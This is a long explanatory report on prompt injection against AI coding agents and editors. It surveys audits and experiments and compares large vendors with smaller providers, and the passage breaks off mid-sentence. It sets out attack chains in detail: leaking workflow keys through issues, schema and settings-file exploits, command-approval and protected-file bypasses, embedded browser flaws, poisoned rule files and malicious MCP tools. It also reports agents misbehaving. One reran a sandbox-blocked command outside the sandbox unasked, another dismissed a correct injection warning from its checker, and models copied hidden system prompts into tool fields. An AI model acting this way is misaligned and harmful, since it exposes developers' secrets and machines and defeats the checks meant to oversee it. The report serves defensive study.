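# Prompt injection across AI developer tools: how widespread it is, and whether smaller providers are as well protected as large vendors

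## How text from a stranger can control a developer tool

Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a language model. The attacker writes instructions into text that the model is only supposed to process, and the model follows them. In the indirect form, the attacker has no access to the software, but leaves the text on a web page, in a document or in a bug report, where someone else's tool reads it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it for interview.

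AI developer tools read a lot of text written by strangers, such as issues (the public bug reports and requests attached to a software project), README files, web documentation and descriptions of add-ons. Most of these tools are now coding agents, in which the model edits files, runs commands and calls other services. Maloyan and Namiot (2026) date that change to about 2024 in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*. Chat assistants came in the two years before that, and earlier tools only suggested the next piece of code.

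Many professional developers now use coding agents daily, though surveys disagree on how many. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), based on more than 15,000 professional developers, found that 90% used a coding agent at work at least weekly in May–July 2026, and 68% daily. JetBrains itself sells a coding agent. In an April 2026 poll by Stack Overflow (2026), a question-and-answer site for programmers, 37% of respondents used AI agents at work every day (40% of the developers among them), up from 14% in 2025. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), with more than 30,000 respondents, put daily use at 73%, but only among people who already use coding assistants or agents. Stack Overflow's respondents are not a random sample, as Our World in Data points out, because frequent visitors are more likely to see the survey. Together, the surveys suggest that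 somewhere between two fifths and two thirds of professional developers run an agent daily.

### Why a model confuses data with instructions

Developers have largely solved a similar problem in older software, SQL injection. In this attack, someone types database commands into a form field, and a poorly written program passes them to the database as if the programmer had written them. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command separate from the user's text, so the database never executes the text. David C argues that a language model has nowhere to enforce such a separation. The model receives instructions and quoted text alike as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text), from which it predicts the next token.

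Model makers use role tags to mark whether each stretch of text came from the user or from a tool such as a web browser. They train the model to obey the user and to treat tool output only as information. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether the tags determine how the model represents text internally. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in each role tag in turn and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the words were the same, the classifier could learn only the tag's effect. When the researchers then mislabelled real user messages as tool output, the classifier still gave an average probability of 76–88%, depending on the model, that the text was from the user, and less than 20% that it was from a tool. The wording therefore affected the model's internal representation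 more than the tag did.

This confusion also predicts which attacks work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a secret file, Ye and colleagues kept the malicious command fixed and varied only the text around it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least strongly as user text, and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly. The four models they probed had 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may be better at distinguishing user text from other text. The result still matters for interpreting any test score, since a model can refuse an injected command either because it identifies where the text came from or because the command resembles attacks in its training data. In the second case, the model may not resist an attack that is worded differently.

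A successful injection into a chat assistant usually produces a bad answer, but an agent can act on the injected text, because it works in a loop of planning a step, carrying it out and checking the result. Lazzaro (2025), in *AI coding tools exploded in 2025*, quotes the security executive John Cranney as saying that these tools "work within the privilege level of the developer executing them". An unconfined agent can therefore access whatever the developer can from the same terminal, which may include private source code, cloud credentials and permission to publish a release.

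### An issue that asks for a secret

Suppose a project on GitHub, the code-hosting site, receives more issues than its maintainers can sort. The maintainers set up an agentic workflow, an automated job that runs a language model whenever someone opens an issue. The model reads the issue and attaches a label such as "bug" or "question".

1. An outsider opens an issue. It starts with an ordinary complaint about a login button. Below that, perhaps in a comment that GitHub does not display to human readers, is a passage worded like extra guidance from the project. It tells the agent to copy a secret key into the issue.
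2. The workflow inserts the whole text into the prompt, next to the maintainers' own instructions.
3. The model treats the passage as one more step of its task.
4. The job holds secret keys because it needs them to work. One pays for the model, and another lets the agent change issues.
5. The agent also has a command for editing issues, which it uses to apply labels. It now uses that command to write the keys into the issue's text, on a public page, where the outsider reads them.

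Nobody at the project has to click on anything. *PromptPwnd*, a report by Daelman for the security company Aikido, describes nearly this sequence in the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. The job there had a key for the Gemini model, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token. Aikido reproduced the leak on a private copy with test credentials, and Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report. As a precaution, Google's developers had passed the issue text through environment variables, which keeps a hostile string from running directly as a shell command. This didn't prevent the injection, because the model still received the text.

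*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines a simplified issue labeller adapted from OpenAI's Codex repository, in which an agent returns a list of labels and a separate script applies them. An outsider's text can steer the agent directly, or it can shape the agent's answer and reach the script that way. OpenAI's reusable component normally runs only for people with write access to the project, but this workflow's settings let anyone trigger it, including an attacker. The settings are probably this open because a labeller that ignored outsiders would miss most of the issues it is meant to sort.

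### Three conditions for theft

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) is the standard account of when prompt injection becomes dangerous. Its author, Simon Willison, is a programmer who writes about AI security and coined the term "prompt injection". He lists three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can leak the private data to whoever wrote the untrusted content. The Gemini CLI labeller had access to the keys, read issues written by strangers, and could send data out with the edit command.

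A single add-on can give a model everything this attack needs. Willison's example is GitHub's official server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. The server could read public issues, open private repositories and create pull requests (proposed code changes), so an instruction in a public issue could lead the model to copy private code into a public pull request.

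The three conditions describe data theft, but an agent that can run commands can also do damage without sending anything out, such as deleting files or adding a backdoor to code that other people will install. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses two broader terms from conventional security engineering. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. An exploitable path is a route from a source to a sink that a tool's actual settings leave open.

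Vendors have tried to close these paths at different points. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, restricts outgoing network requests by fixed rules. Injected text can still distort an answer, but it has fewer ways to send data out. Anthropic relies more on automated judgement. Its coding agent, Claude Code, has an auto mode that screens actions instead of asking the user to approve each one. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned and published in August 2026, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in that mode. Human approval looks weak by comparison. In a study Anthropic reported alongside the evaluation, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a plainly dangerous command mixed in with routine requests.

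Willison accepts that auto mode beats constant approval prompts, but wants more independent confirmation that it resists prompt injection. He describes an attack it might miss, in which a package's documentation tells the agent to run a helper program before the tests, and the helper steals the data. Honest documentation often gives similar instructions, so a model would find little suspicious in the wording. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully eliminate prompt injection, and OpenAI called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" in a post about its browser, reported by Fortune (2025). The 720 failed attempts are strong evidence about one well-resourced vendor's current product, but much weaker evidence about a different tool, even one that uses the same model.

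### Product types and the parties behind them

Developer tools differ in where they run and whose rights they use, which changes what an injection can reach.

| Product type | Examples | Where it runs, and with whose rights | Usual routes for a stranger's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI editor or editor extension | Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Google Antigravity | The developer's computer, with the developer's rights | Files in a downloaded repository, web pages |
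| Command-line agent | Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI | The developer's computer, with the developer's rights | The same, plus the output of commands |
| Cloud agent | Claude Code for web, Codex Cloud, Jules | Remote servers, with the repository access the user grants | Repository files, issues, web pages |
| Agentic workflow | The issue labeller above | A machine that runs the project's automated jobs, with the project's keys | Issues, pull requests, comments |
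| Add-on | MCP servers, skills, plugins | Alongside any of the others, often with keys of its own | Content the add-on fetches, and its own description |

Third-party add-ons, such as skills (written instructions for a particular kind of task), introduce a second kind of attacker. Maloyan and Namiot distinguish someone who can only post content, such as an issue or a web page, from someone who can publish a tool. The publisher doesn't have to wait for an agent to find a planted page, because the agent reads the add-on's description as part of using it.

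Responsibility for defence is just as divided. In an April 2026 post on trustworthy agents, Anthropic describes an agent as a model, a harness, tools and an environment. Four parties roughly correspond to these layers. The model maker trains the model to resist injected commands. The harness maker writes the surrounding software, which controls what the model reads, which tools it may use and which actions need approval. The add-on publisher supplies further tools. The project that configures the product chooses which keys the agent holds and who may trigger it. On a single developer's machine, the developer makes those choices. Anthropic argues that good training does not make up for a badly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment.

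One company may fill several of these roles. In the Gemini CLI case, Google made the model and the harness and ran the project that configured them. A volunteer who installs the same component in a small repository depends on Google for the model and the harness, but chooses the keys and triggers alone. JetBrains sells its own agent, Junie, and builds Claude Agent, Codex and GitHub Copilot into its editors' AI chat. Willison argues that when a user combines tools from several publishers, no model vendor can protect the combination.

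"Large vendor" here means Microsoft (including GitHub), Google, Amazon, OpenAI or Anthropic. A smaller provider is anyone else who ships an AI developer tool or add-on, from companies with many users to individuals who maintain an add-on in their spare time. In the JetBrains survey, 12% of professional developers used Cursor at work, 9% used JetBrains' own AI tools and 7% used OpenCode, an open-source agent. All three had more users than Google's Antigravity, at 6%. (Claude Code had 39%, GitHub Copilot 21% and Codex 16%; many developers use more than one.) A finding about Cursor, which has a company and paid staff behind it, may not hold for an add-on maintained by one person.

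Size is no guarantee in the other direction either. Both labellers described above came from large vendors' own repositories.

### Five quantities that reports confuse

"How common is prompt injection?" can be a question about any of five things:

- Products with a known flaw. One working demonstration is enough to put a product on this list, so the count depends partly on how hard researchers have looked.
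- Deployments with an exploitable path. A flawed product may be harmless under careful settings, and a sound one may be open under careless settings. Wang and colleagues measured this quantity when they confirmed 496 exploitable cases in a collection of 13,392 agentic workflows.
- Attempts made, meaning injections that someone has actually planted for a tool to read.
- Attempts that succeed. Laboratory tests report this as an attack success rate, a share of the attacks the testers chose to run. Multiplying that share by the number of attempts seen in the wild would give a meaningless figure, because real attackers use different text against different settings.
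- Harm done, such as stolen keys, altered code or deleted files.

The Gemini CLI case involved an exploitable path and a successful test, but Aikido reported no theft. Aikido also writes that at least five Fortune 500 companies "are impacted", though it says only some workflows have confirmed exploit paths. The figure counts companies where the pattern was found, which is a looser standard than proof that an outsider could gain access. Aikido sells a scanner for this flaw.

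In December 2025, Lazzaro found a similar gap across the industry. Researchers had reported critical vulnerabilities in tools from Cursor, GitHub and Google, but no breach of a coding tool had yet led to a wide-scale attack. Few attackers may have tried, most attempts may have failed, or victims may not have noticed, and the number of reported flaws is not enough to tell which.

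## Security researchers' audits of AI editors and assistants

Security researchers have attacked most of the well-known AI editors and coding assistants and reported their findings. In December 2025 Ari Marzouk published the results of six months of this work under the name IDEsaster. (An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a code editor with tools for running and testing programs.) Marzouk found more than 30 vulnerabilities, according to The Hacker News (2025), in products including Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. At publication, 24 had CVE numbers, the identifiers used in the shared international catalogue of security flaws. Marzouk was most surprised that several attack chains worked on every AI editor in the audit.

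### Old editor features in an agent's hands

Each IDEsaster attack has three steps. First, injected text takes control of the model. The agent then uses tools it can call without approval, such as those for reading and writing files. Finally, something the agent has written triggers an ordinary feature of the base editor, the existing code editor that the AI product extends or copies. Earlier attacks exploited flawed tools or changed the agent's own configuration, whereas Marzouk's use the base editor's features.

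The clearest example involves JSON, a common text format for settings and data. A JSON file can give the web address of a schema, which describes the fields the file may contain. The editor downloads the schema to suggest completions and mark mistakes. In the attack, the agent reads a file of secrets, then writes a JSON file whose schema address points to the attacker's server and includes the stolen text. The editor requests the schema, and the attacker reads the secret in the server's log.

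In this attack the editor, rather than the agent, sends the network request, so making the agent ask before every request would not help. Before agents, the download gave away very little, because a file written by a stranger couldn't contain the developer's secrets. Marzouk thinks the makers of AI editors overlooked such features, treating them as "inherently safe because they've been there for years".

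Two other chains run the attacker's code. In one, the agent edits the editor's settings file so that the path to a helper program points to a malicious file. In the other, it makes a similar change in a workspace file, which configures a project with several folders. Both work only if the agent is allowed to write files without asking. The Hacker News reports that products allow this by default for files inside the project, so the user doesn't have to click on anything.

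### Which products share the flaws

Many AI editors are forks (modified copies) of Microsoft's free editor, Visual Studio Code (VS Code), and other AI products are extensions that run inside it. Attack techniques therefore carry over from one product to another, as the security company Knostic points out in its demonstration with a malicious extension.

The table shows the products for which The Hacker News lists specific chains. "CVE" means the flaw had a CVE number by December 2025, and a dash means the article names no such case.

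| Product | Maker | Base editor | Schema leak | Settings file | Workspace file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft (large) | VS Code | No CVE | CVE | CVE |
| Kiro | Amazon (large) | VS Code | No CVE | – | – |
| Claude Code | Anthropic (large) | Works with several | Security warning | Security warning | – |
| Cursor | Anysphere (smaller) | VS Code | CVE | CVE | CVE |
| Roo Code | Roo Code (smaller) | VS Code | CVE | CVE | CVE |
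| Junie | JetBrains (smaller) | JetBrains' editors | CVE | – | – |
| Zed | Zed Industries (smaller) | Zed | – | CVE | – |

Windsurf and Cline, also VS Code products from smaller providers, were vulnerable too, but the article doesn't match them to a chain.

Inheritance from VS Code explains much of this table, but not all of it. The schema leak also worked in Junie, which runs in JetBrains' editors, and those have a separate codebase. Companies independently made their editors download schemas for convenience, and each created the same vulnerability when it added an agent that could write files.

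### What the makers have fixed since

Cursor closed the schema leak early, in version 0.51.0. Until then, its editor downloaded schemas by default and without confirmation, according to *CVE-2025-49150* (2025), the entry for the flaw by INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute. The download is now off by default, so the editor no longer offers completions and explanations for many JSON files. In *Add setting json.schemaDownload.trustedDomains*, a request on Cursor's forum, a user wrote that VS Code had solved the problem with a list of trusted domains and that Cursor had not adopted it. A reply in another thread, *Lack of JSON support due to CVE-2025-49150*, confirms that Cursor had only an on/off switch, which users can set separately for each project.

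So Microsoft's more precise protection had not reached Cursor when those users wrote, though Cursor had protected people with a blunter method. Extensions such as Cline and Roo Code run inside VS Code, so their users should get Microsoft's change when they update the editor, without any work by the extensions' maintainers. For this flaw, a volunteer's extension may therefore be better protected than a well-funded company's fork of VS Code.

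AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a bulletin from October, responds to blog posts from a series called the Month of AI Bugs. Injected text in a file could make the agent run commands without confirmation if the user had a chat session open and the agent accessed the file. Amazon fixed this in Kiro by having it ask the developer for explicit confirmation from version 0.1.42 onward.

New flaws kept turning up in both products:

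- In December 2025 Aaron Portnoy of the security company Mindgard reported that a folder whose name contained instructions could make Kiro visit an attacker's website and submit the contents of local files. The route was a product feature called Kiro Powers, according to AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities.
- Kiro versions before 0.8.0 could run an attacker's code when a user opened a maliciously prepared project. AWS's *Arbitrary code execution via crafted project files in Kiro IDE* (2026) attributes this to a poorly enforced trust boundary and does not mention injection.
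- The security company Novee got Cursor to run code through Git hooks, scripts that the version-control program Git starts automatically at certain moments. The user only had to have the agent clone a public repository. Cursor finished its fix in February 2026, as Hackread's *Cursor AI IDE Vulnerability Allows Code Execution Via Hidden Git Hooks* (2026) reports.
- Another company, Straiker, reported a chain to Cursor in early February that gave an attacker lasting remote access to the machine. Cursor 3.0 includes a fix, according to SecurityWeek.

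Git hooks and project files that start programs are much older than AI editors. The editors' makers have been fixing one attack route at a time, but the older software around the agent still has many features that nobody designed with agents in mind.

### Bad Vibes

*Bad Vibes*, a talk by Ashkenazi and Tsukerman at Black Hat Asia 2026, covered more products than IDEsaster. They began the work at CyberArk Labs and continued it at Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products. The talk's title mentions 70 successes, but they had filed at least 81 reports by the time they stopped counting. They assumed that the injection had worked and studied what an attacker could then do with the agent.

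One group of flaws is in how products approve commands. Agents run so many commands that most products automatically approve those on a list of harmless ones, such as showing the contents of a folder. But a single line can contain several commands, so the product has to split the line and check each part. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman reported 26 cases in which a product missed something in this check.

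Gemini CLI's check for approved commands failed on Windows in two ways. At first, a bug made the tool check only the beginning of the line, so anything after an approved command also ran. Google's fix analysed the whole line as PowerShell, Microsoft's command language. But PowerShell is a full programming language and can start programs in ways the analysis didn't recognise as commands, so an attacker could still run a program without the check catching it.

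The other large group, 43 reports by the speakers' count, concerns protected files. An agent has to edit the project, but the project folder also holds configuration files that can start a program or widen the agent's permissions. Products therefore require approval before the agent changes certain files. The researchers got around this by writing a protected file's name differently, for instance with different capitalization. In Claude Code, permission to edit files also covered moving and copying them, but the check on protected files did not apply to those operations. The risk also depends on the base editor. Git's configuration can name a helper program that watches for file changes, and editors based on VS Code start that program immediately.

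The speakers' tables break the reports down by product, which allows a rough comparison by size of maker. The rows for commands and files add up to 68 reports on 22 products. Ten of these products come from large vendors, if Trae, made by the Chinese technology company ByteDance, is included. They have 40 reports, an average of four each. The 12 products from smaller providers have 28 reports, an average of about two each, and 11 of the 28 concern Cursor.

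These counts don't establish that large vendors' tools are less secure, because researchers have good reason to focus on products that have many users and pay bounties. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman earned about $50,000 in bounties from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Cursor, whose products account for 35 of the 68 reports. Bounties can't be the whole explanation, since Amazon's Kiro has nine reports and Amazon is not among the companies that paid. The speakers also reported 13 sandbox escapes, all in tools from large vendors or Cursor, but a product with no sandbox can't have that kind of flaw.

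CVE numbers would give the opposite impression. Including reserved numbers that were not yet public, six of the 40 reports on large vendors' products had led to a CVE number, compared with 10 of the 28 on smaller providers' products. None of the 16 reports on Codex and Kiro had led to one. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman say that most of the big companies fixed bugs quickly but were slow to assign numbers. A developer who compared tools by CVE count would therefore underestimate the flaws in some of the most heavily used ones.

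The speakers say that some vendors, mostly larger ones, try hard to offer both security and autonomy, while others make the user choose between them. This is an impression from dealing with the companies, and they give no measurements for it, but it fits the sandbox table, which includes only well-resourced makers.

### Browsers inside coding tools

Many coding tools now include a web browser that the agent uses to preview apps or read documentation. Researchers had found ways to exploit these browsers before autumn 2026. In an attack on Cursor described by BeyondMachines, the victim clicks a link that opens the editor with a prompt already filled in, and the prompt sends the built-in browser to the attacker's site. A different flaw in Cursor's cloud agent let a web page connect to an unprotected part of the agent and run code in the session. Cursor fixed that flaw on 31 March 2026, according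 to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-61613*.

On 29 October 2026, Forever Security published flaws in the browsers built into Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, a pattern it calls EMBRACE. Forever sells monitoring for AI agents, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*, points out that its report is therefore also advertising, but finds the technical details well documented. Zorz (2026), in *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, lists the three rules of ordinary browsers that Forever tested: a web page can't run commands on the computer, a local file can't read the user's other files, and only the browser itself decides what the address bar shows. Each vendor had loosened its browser's restrictions to make it more useful to the agent, and one of the rules failed in each product.

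In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, a local page could read files anywhere on the disk. The attacker prepares a project that looks like a routine financial report. The developer asks the assistant to set it up as the README describes, and the assistant offers a link to a page in the project. Clicking the link starts a script that searches the disk and sends out what it finds. On Forever's test machine, the script collected login keys, access tokens and private documents. VS Code and Claude Desktop restricted a local page to its project folder, but they didn't restrict background scripts that the page started. Codex had neither restriction.

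Prompt injection plays only a small part in this attack. The README leads the assistant to offer the link, but the developer asked the assistant to follow the README, and an ordinary script carries out the theft. Better training against injected commands would probably not have prevented the attack.

The attack on Cursor is a much clearer case of injection. A web page could place content directly in the agent's input. The page showed the developer a harmless-looking button that hid instructions for the agent. The agent read these and asked to run an installation command, which the developer could approve by pressing Enter. Cursor's sandbox blocked the first attempt, and the agent then repeated the command outside the sandbox, although nothing on the page had told it to. Forever found that the attack's success depended on which model the user had chosen.

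In Copilot's browser preview, a page could show a false address, such as that of GitHub's login page, to both the user and the agent. An attacker could use this to steal passwords, but only if the victim typed one in.

Four of the five tools come from large vendors, whose responses varied. GitHub had found and fixed the Copilot flaw before Forever reported it. Cursor, the only smaller provider, fixed its flaw in three weeks but did not reply to Forever or publish an advisory. OpenAI had not replied to a report from 27 July, but told *The Register*, a technology news site, that it was working on a fix. Microsoft rejected the report on VS Code. The flaws in Codex and VS Code were still open on 29 October.

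Microsoft's reason was Workspace Trust, a prompt that asks developers whether they trust a project folder. The argument has some force, since a developer who trusts and builds a project has usually let its code run anyway. But few people expect opening a report page to expose every file on the disk. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research for Forever, told Zorz that a coding agent is unusable in an untrusted project, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". Microsoft had already changed the prompt in June 2026 to let developers look through a new folder before trusting it (GitHub, 2026), but this doesn't change what the browser can read afterwards.

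Anthropic also cited Workspace Trust when it rejected Forever's 23 July report on Claude Desktop. It then accepted an equivalent report that another company, Noma Security, filed a day later, so what counts as a vulnerability can apparently depend on who reads the report.

### What the audits can measure

The attacks need quite different things from the user.

| Attack | Must the model follow an attacker's instruction? | What the user must do or allow |
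|---|---|---|
| IDEsaster: schema leak | Yes | In Cursor before 0.51.0, no confirmation of the download |
| IDEsaster: settings and workspace files | Yes | Automatic approval of file writes, the default inside the project |
| Bad Vibes: commands | Yes | Automatic approval of some commands, from a default list or the user's own |
| Amazon Q and Kiro, October 2025 | Yes | An open chat session in which the agent accesses the malicious file |
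| EMBRACE: file theft | Only to offer a link | One click |
| EMBRACE: Cursor | Yes | A visit to the page and one press of Enter |
| EMBRACE: Copilot | No | Belief in a false address |

Several of these attacks work under default settings, which makes them more serious than flaws that appear only in a careless configuration. But IDEsaster and Bad Vibes both start from an injection that has already succeeded, and neither reports how often that happens. INCIBE's entry for the Cursor flaw includes the same condition and lists a severity of 5.9 out of 10. This difference in starting point explains why Claude Code can have ten entries in the Bad Vibes tables for commands and files even though none of the 720 injection attempts in Anthropic's evaluation succeeded. Anthropic tested whether hostile text could get an action past the model and its safeguards, while the Bad Vibes talk covered the damage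 an attacker could do after taking control of the agent. The two also tested different versions of the product.

Marzouk's statement that every tool was vulnerable does not measure prevalence, though it could have if the tools had been drawn at random from all AI editors. The Hacker News names nine affected products: the seven in the table above, plus Windsurf and Cline. If a share *p* of all products had such a flaw, the chance of finding it in all nine products of a random sample would be *p*⁹, which is below 5% whenever *p* is below about 72%. Such a result would be good evidence that at least seven in ten products were vulnerable.

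But most of the nine are products well known to developers. Their results are also not independent, because six are built on VS Code and a single feature of that editor can decide all six. Bad Vibes covers lesser-known tools, such as CodeBuff and Zencoder, but its tables list only products in which the speakers found a problem and don't show how many others they tried. The talk's abstract, reproduced in Thinkst's listing, *Bad Vibes* (2026), describes an industry "collectively making similar, fundamental mistakes". The evidence supports this well for the 22 listed products, but it can't show what percentage of all products are affected.

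Adding up the audits' totals would also count some flaws more than once. Forever and Noma independently reported the same flaw in Claude Desktop, and there are probably other duplicates that no one has noticed, since Marzouk and the Bad Vibes speakers both attacked settings files in several of the same tools.

Unaudited products are probably no safer than the audited ones. The well-known tools have been through several rounds of reports and fixes, while an obscure one may have been through none. A simple tool has fewer features to exploit, and one without a browser can't have the EMBRACE flaws. But a new fork of VS Code that adds a file-writing agent starts with many of the features that Marzouk exploited, and its makers can't restrict them until they know about them.

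## Controlled attack experiments on complete tools

IDEsaster and Bad Vibes both started from an agent that an attacker already controlled. Several academic groups have measured the earlier step, in which the attacker gains control. They plant hostile text where a working product will read it, give the product an ordinary task and record what the agent does. The outcome depends on the combination of model, harness and settings, so a score may not hold for the same product with a different model.

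### Poisoned rule files in Cursor and Copilot

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, September 2025, revised April 2026) reports an early large measurement made with an automated test called AIShellJack. The test puts the attack in rule files, which are instruction files that developers often copy from public collections. The researchers took five rule files from a popular collection, paired each with a real project and inserted one of 314 payloads at a time. The payloads covered 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do to computer systems, such as searching for passwords or creating user accounts.

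The user made a harmless request to refactor the code (tidy its structure without changing what it does) according to the rules. Both editors had permission to run any command without asking. A script compared the commands the agent ran with the ones the attack called for. It accepted partial matches, which could have inflated the results, but the researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand and found the script 99.1% accurate. Of the successful attacks, 89.6% carried out the whole malicious action.

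The researchers compared all the combinations of editor and model on one TypeScript project:

| Editor | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Chosen automatically by Cursor | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% (73.9% in the paper's breakdown of failures) |
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

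On the other four projects, which they tested only with Cursor's automatic choice of model, the attacks succeeded 66.9% to 84.1% of the time.

Attacks on the same model succeeded much more often in Cursor than in Copilot, by 17 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and more than 30 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 314 payloads, these differences are too large to be chance, although they come from a single project. In *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attribute the attacks' success to "a fundamental architectural flaw", because the model receives trusted and untrusted text in one stream. This may explain why no combination of tool and model was safe, but it can't explain why two products running the same model differed so much.

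Newer models and versions have replaced everything in the table, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. Two follow-up tests are more relevant today. The first examined whether an editor would be safe if it couldn't run commands directly. The researchers changed the payload so that the agent would write the malicious command into the project's main program, and 277 of 314 attempts produced a file containing malicious code. That code runs when the developer starts the program, so requiring approval for each command the agent runs would not stop it.

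The second test varied the wording, using 20 payloads. Changing the user's request made little difference, with 15 to 19 attacks succeeding each time. Changing the text around the malicious instruction mattered far more. When the researchers removed the heading that presented it as a compulsory first step, at most one attack in 20 worked. (The user's task may matter more in other settings. *Beyond the Payload* (2026), which tests poisoned repositories, found that attacks succeeded most often when the user asked the agent to run the project's tests. The agents also raised the fewest alerts on that task.)

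Attackers can also automate the search for more effective wording, as *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows. Its attack makes an agent import a package of the attacker's choice in place of a popular one such as NumPy. A program repeatedly rewrites the injected text and tests each version on the attacker's own simulated agent. The paper then tested the attack on OpenHands, an open-source agent, running five models of 7 to 31 billion parameters. On average, the agent imported the wrong package in 79% of tasks. A standard hand-written attack succeeded in 15%, and an older automated method averaged about 45% across the same tests. These models are small, and larger commercial ones may resist better, but a tool that defeats a fixed set of attacks could do much worse against someone who keeps rewriting them.

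### Six tools before and after an update

*Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a study for the software-testing conference ISSTA 2026, covers more products and compares older versions with newer ones. The researchers attacked Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot, Windsurf, Cline and Trae through a malicious MCP tool that the user had installed.

To prepare, the attacker uses a private copy of the product and offers the agent a tool with a required field for the system prompt, the maker's hidden standing instructions. Many models that refuse to reveal this prompt in conversation will copy it into the field. The attacker learns from the prompt what the agent's command-running tool is called and how the maker formats instructions.

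On the victim's machine, the malicious tool's description then claims that the agent must call the tool before doing anything else. When the agent does, the tool's reply contains instructions to download and run a script. Splitting the attack this way worked much better than putting everything in the description. In each trial the user asked only for a maze game, and the researchers tried each combination of tool and model up to ten times.

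| Tool | Versions (older, newer) | Older version | Newer version, older models | Newer version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | Newer version, GPT-5.5 | Newer version, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.0.37, 2.1.138 | 60–70% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| Cursor | 1.7.39, 3.3.30 | 40–100% | 10–20% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Windsurf | 1.12.27, 2.2.17 | 50–100% | 50–100% | 0% | 10% | 100% |
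| Cline | 3.20.8, 3.82.0 | 20–100% | 30–100% | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| Trae | 3.0.2, 3.5.57 | 20–80% | – | – | 0% | 100% |
| Copilot | 1.106.1 | 20–100% | – | – | – | – |

A range gives the lowest and highest rate among the models tested, and a dash means there was no test. The researchers could not retest Copilot because GitHub stopped selling new individual subscriptions while they were revising the paper.

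Every older version ran the attacker's command at least some of the time, whichever model it used. As an extra safeguard, Claude Code used a second model to check commands before they ran. In the case the researchers describe, this second model correctly flagged the command as an injection. But the main model had already accepted the attacker's explanation, so it treated the warning as a false alarm and ran the command.

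The fourth column separates the effect of the harness from that of the model. With Claude Sonnet 4, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 10% between the older and newer versions of Cursor, and from 60% to zero in Claude Code. It fell only from 100% to 90% in Cline and from 60% to 50% in Windsurf. Xie and colleagues credit a redesign in both Cursor and Claude Code, which now show the model only the names of installed tools at first, so a hostile description no longer enters every conversation.

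They call this redesign the decisive defence, but their results don't support their claim that tools without it remain exposed whichever model they use. The attack never succeeded in Cline or Windsurf, which lacked the redesign, when they ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.7. The redesigned Cursor still ran the attacker's command in 10–30% of attempts with three other models. The redesign does lower the risk for people who choose a weaker model, whereas a resistant model protects only the people who select it. In Cline, where users supply their own access to a model, the attack's success rate was 0% with the two Claude models and 100% with Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.20.

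The zeros for Cursor and Claude Code also warrant some caution, because the attack starts from the description, which the redesign hides, and the paper reports no attack rebuilt around the new design. An attacker could try to give the tool a name and purpose that would lead the agent to select it for an ordinary task. Two scanners that look for suspicious commands in a tool's metadata and in records of its calls detected the researchers' payloads for all six products, but the researchers had not tried to disguise those payloads.

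### Real workflows in throwaway repositories

Agentic workflows are harder to test realistically because the result depends on how the hosting platform stores keys and which jobs it allows to run. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, June 2026, revised November) therefore runs the attacks on GitHub itself. Its program creates a new repository, installs a workflow, opens a pull request or issue containing the attack, waits for the job to finish and deletes the repository.

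The researchers tested five workflows for Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline, using published configurations with one change. They used eleven named attacks to try to steal keys, list private repositories, make a code reviewer overlook a flaw or run up the owner's bill. They ran each applicable combination of attack, workflow and model five times. They judged success from the state of the repository where they could, for example by looking for a key in a public comment. A misleading code review leaves no such trace, so a model judged those cases and the researchers checked each verdict.

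The attack succeeded against at least one model in 15 of the 23 combinations of attack and workflow: three of seven for Claude Code, five of five for Codex, five of eight for Gemini CLI and two of three for Cline. These totals combine old and new models, so they are a poor way to compare the products.

### Why an instruction file works where a description fails

The most effective route was an instruction file inside the pull request. These files (CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, AGENTS.md for Codex and GEMINI.md for Gemini CLI) normally hold the owner's guidance on how to work in the project. An outsider can add one like any other file:

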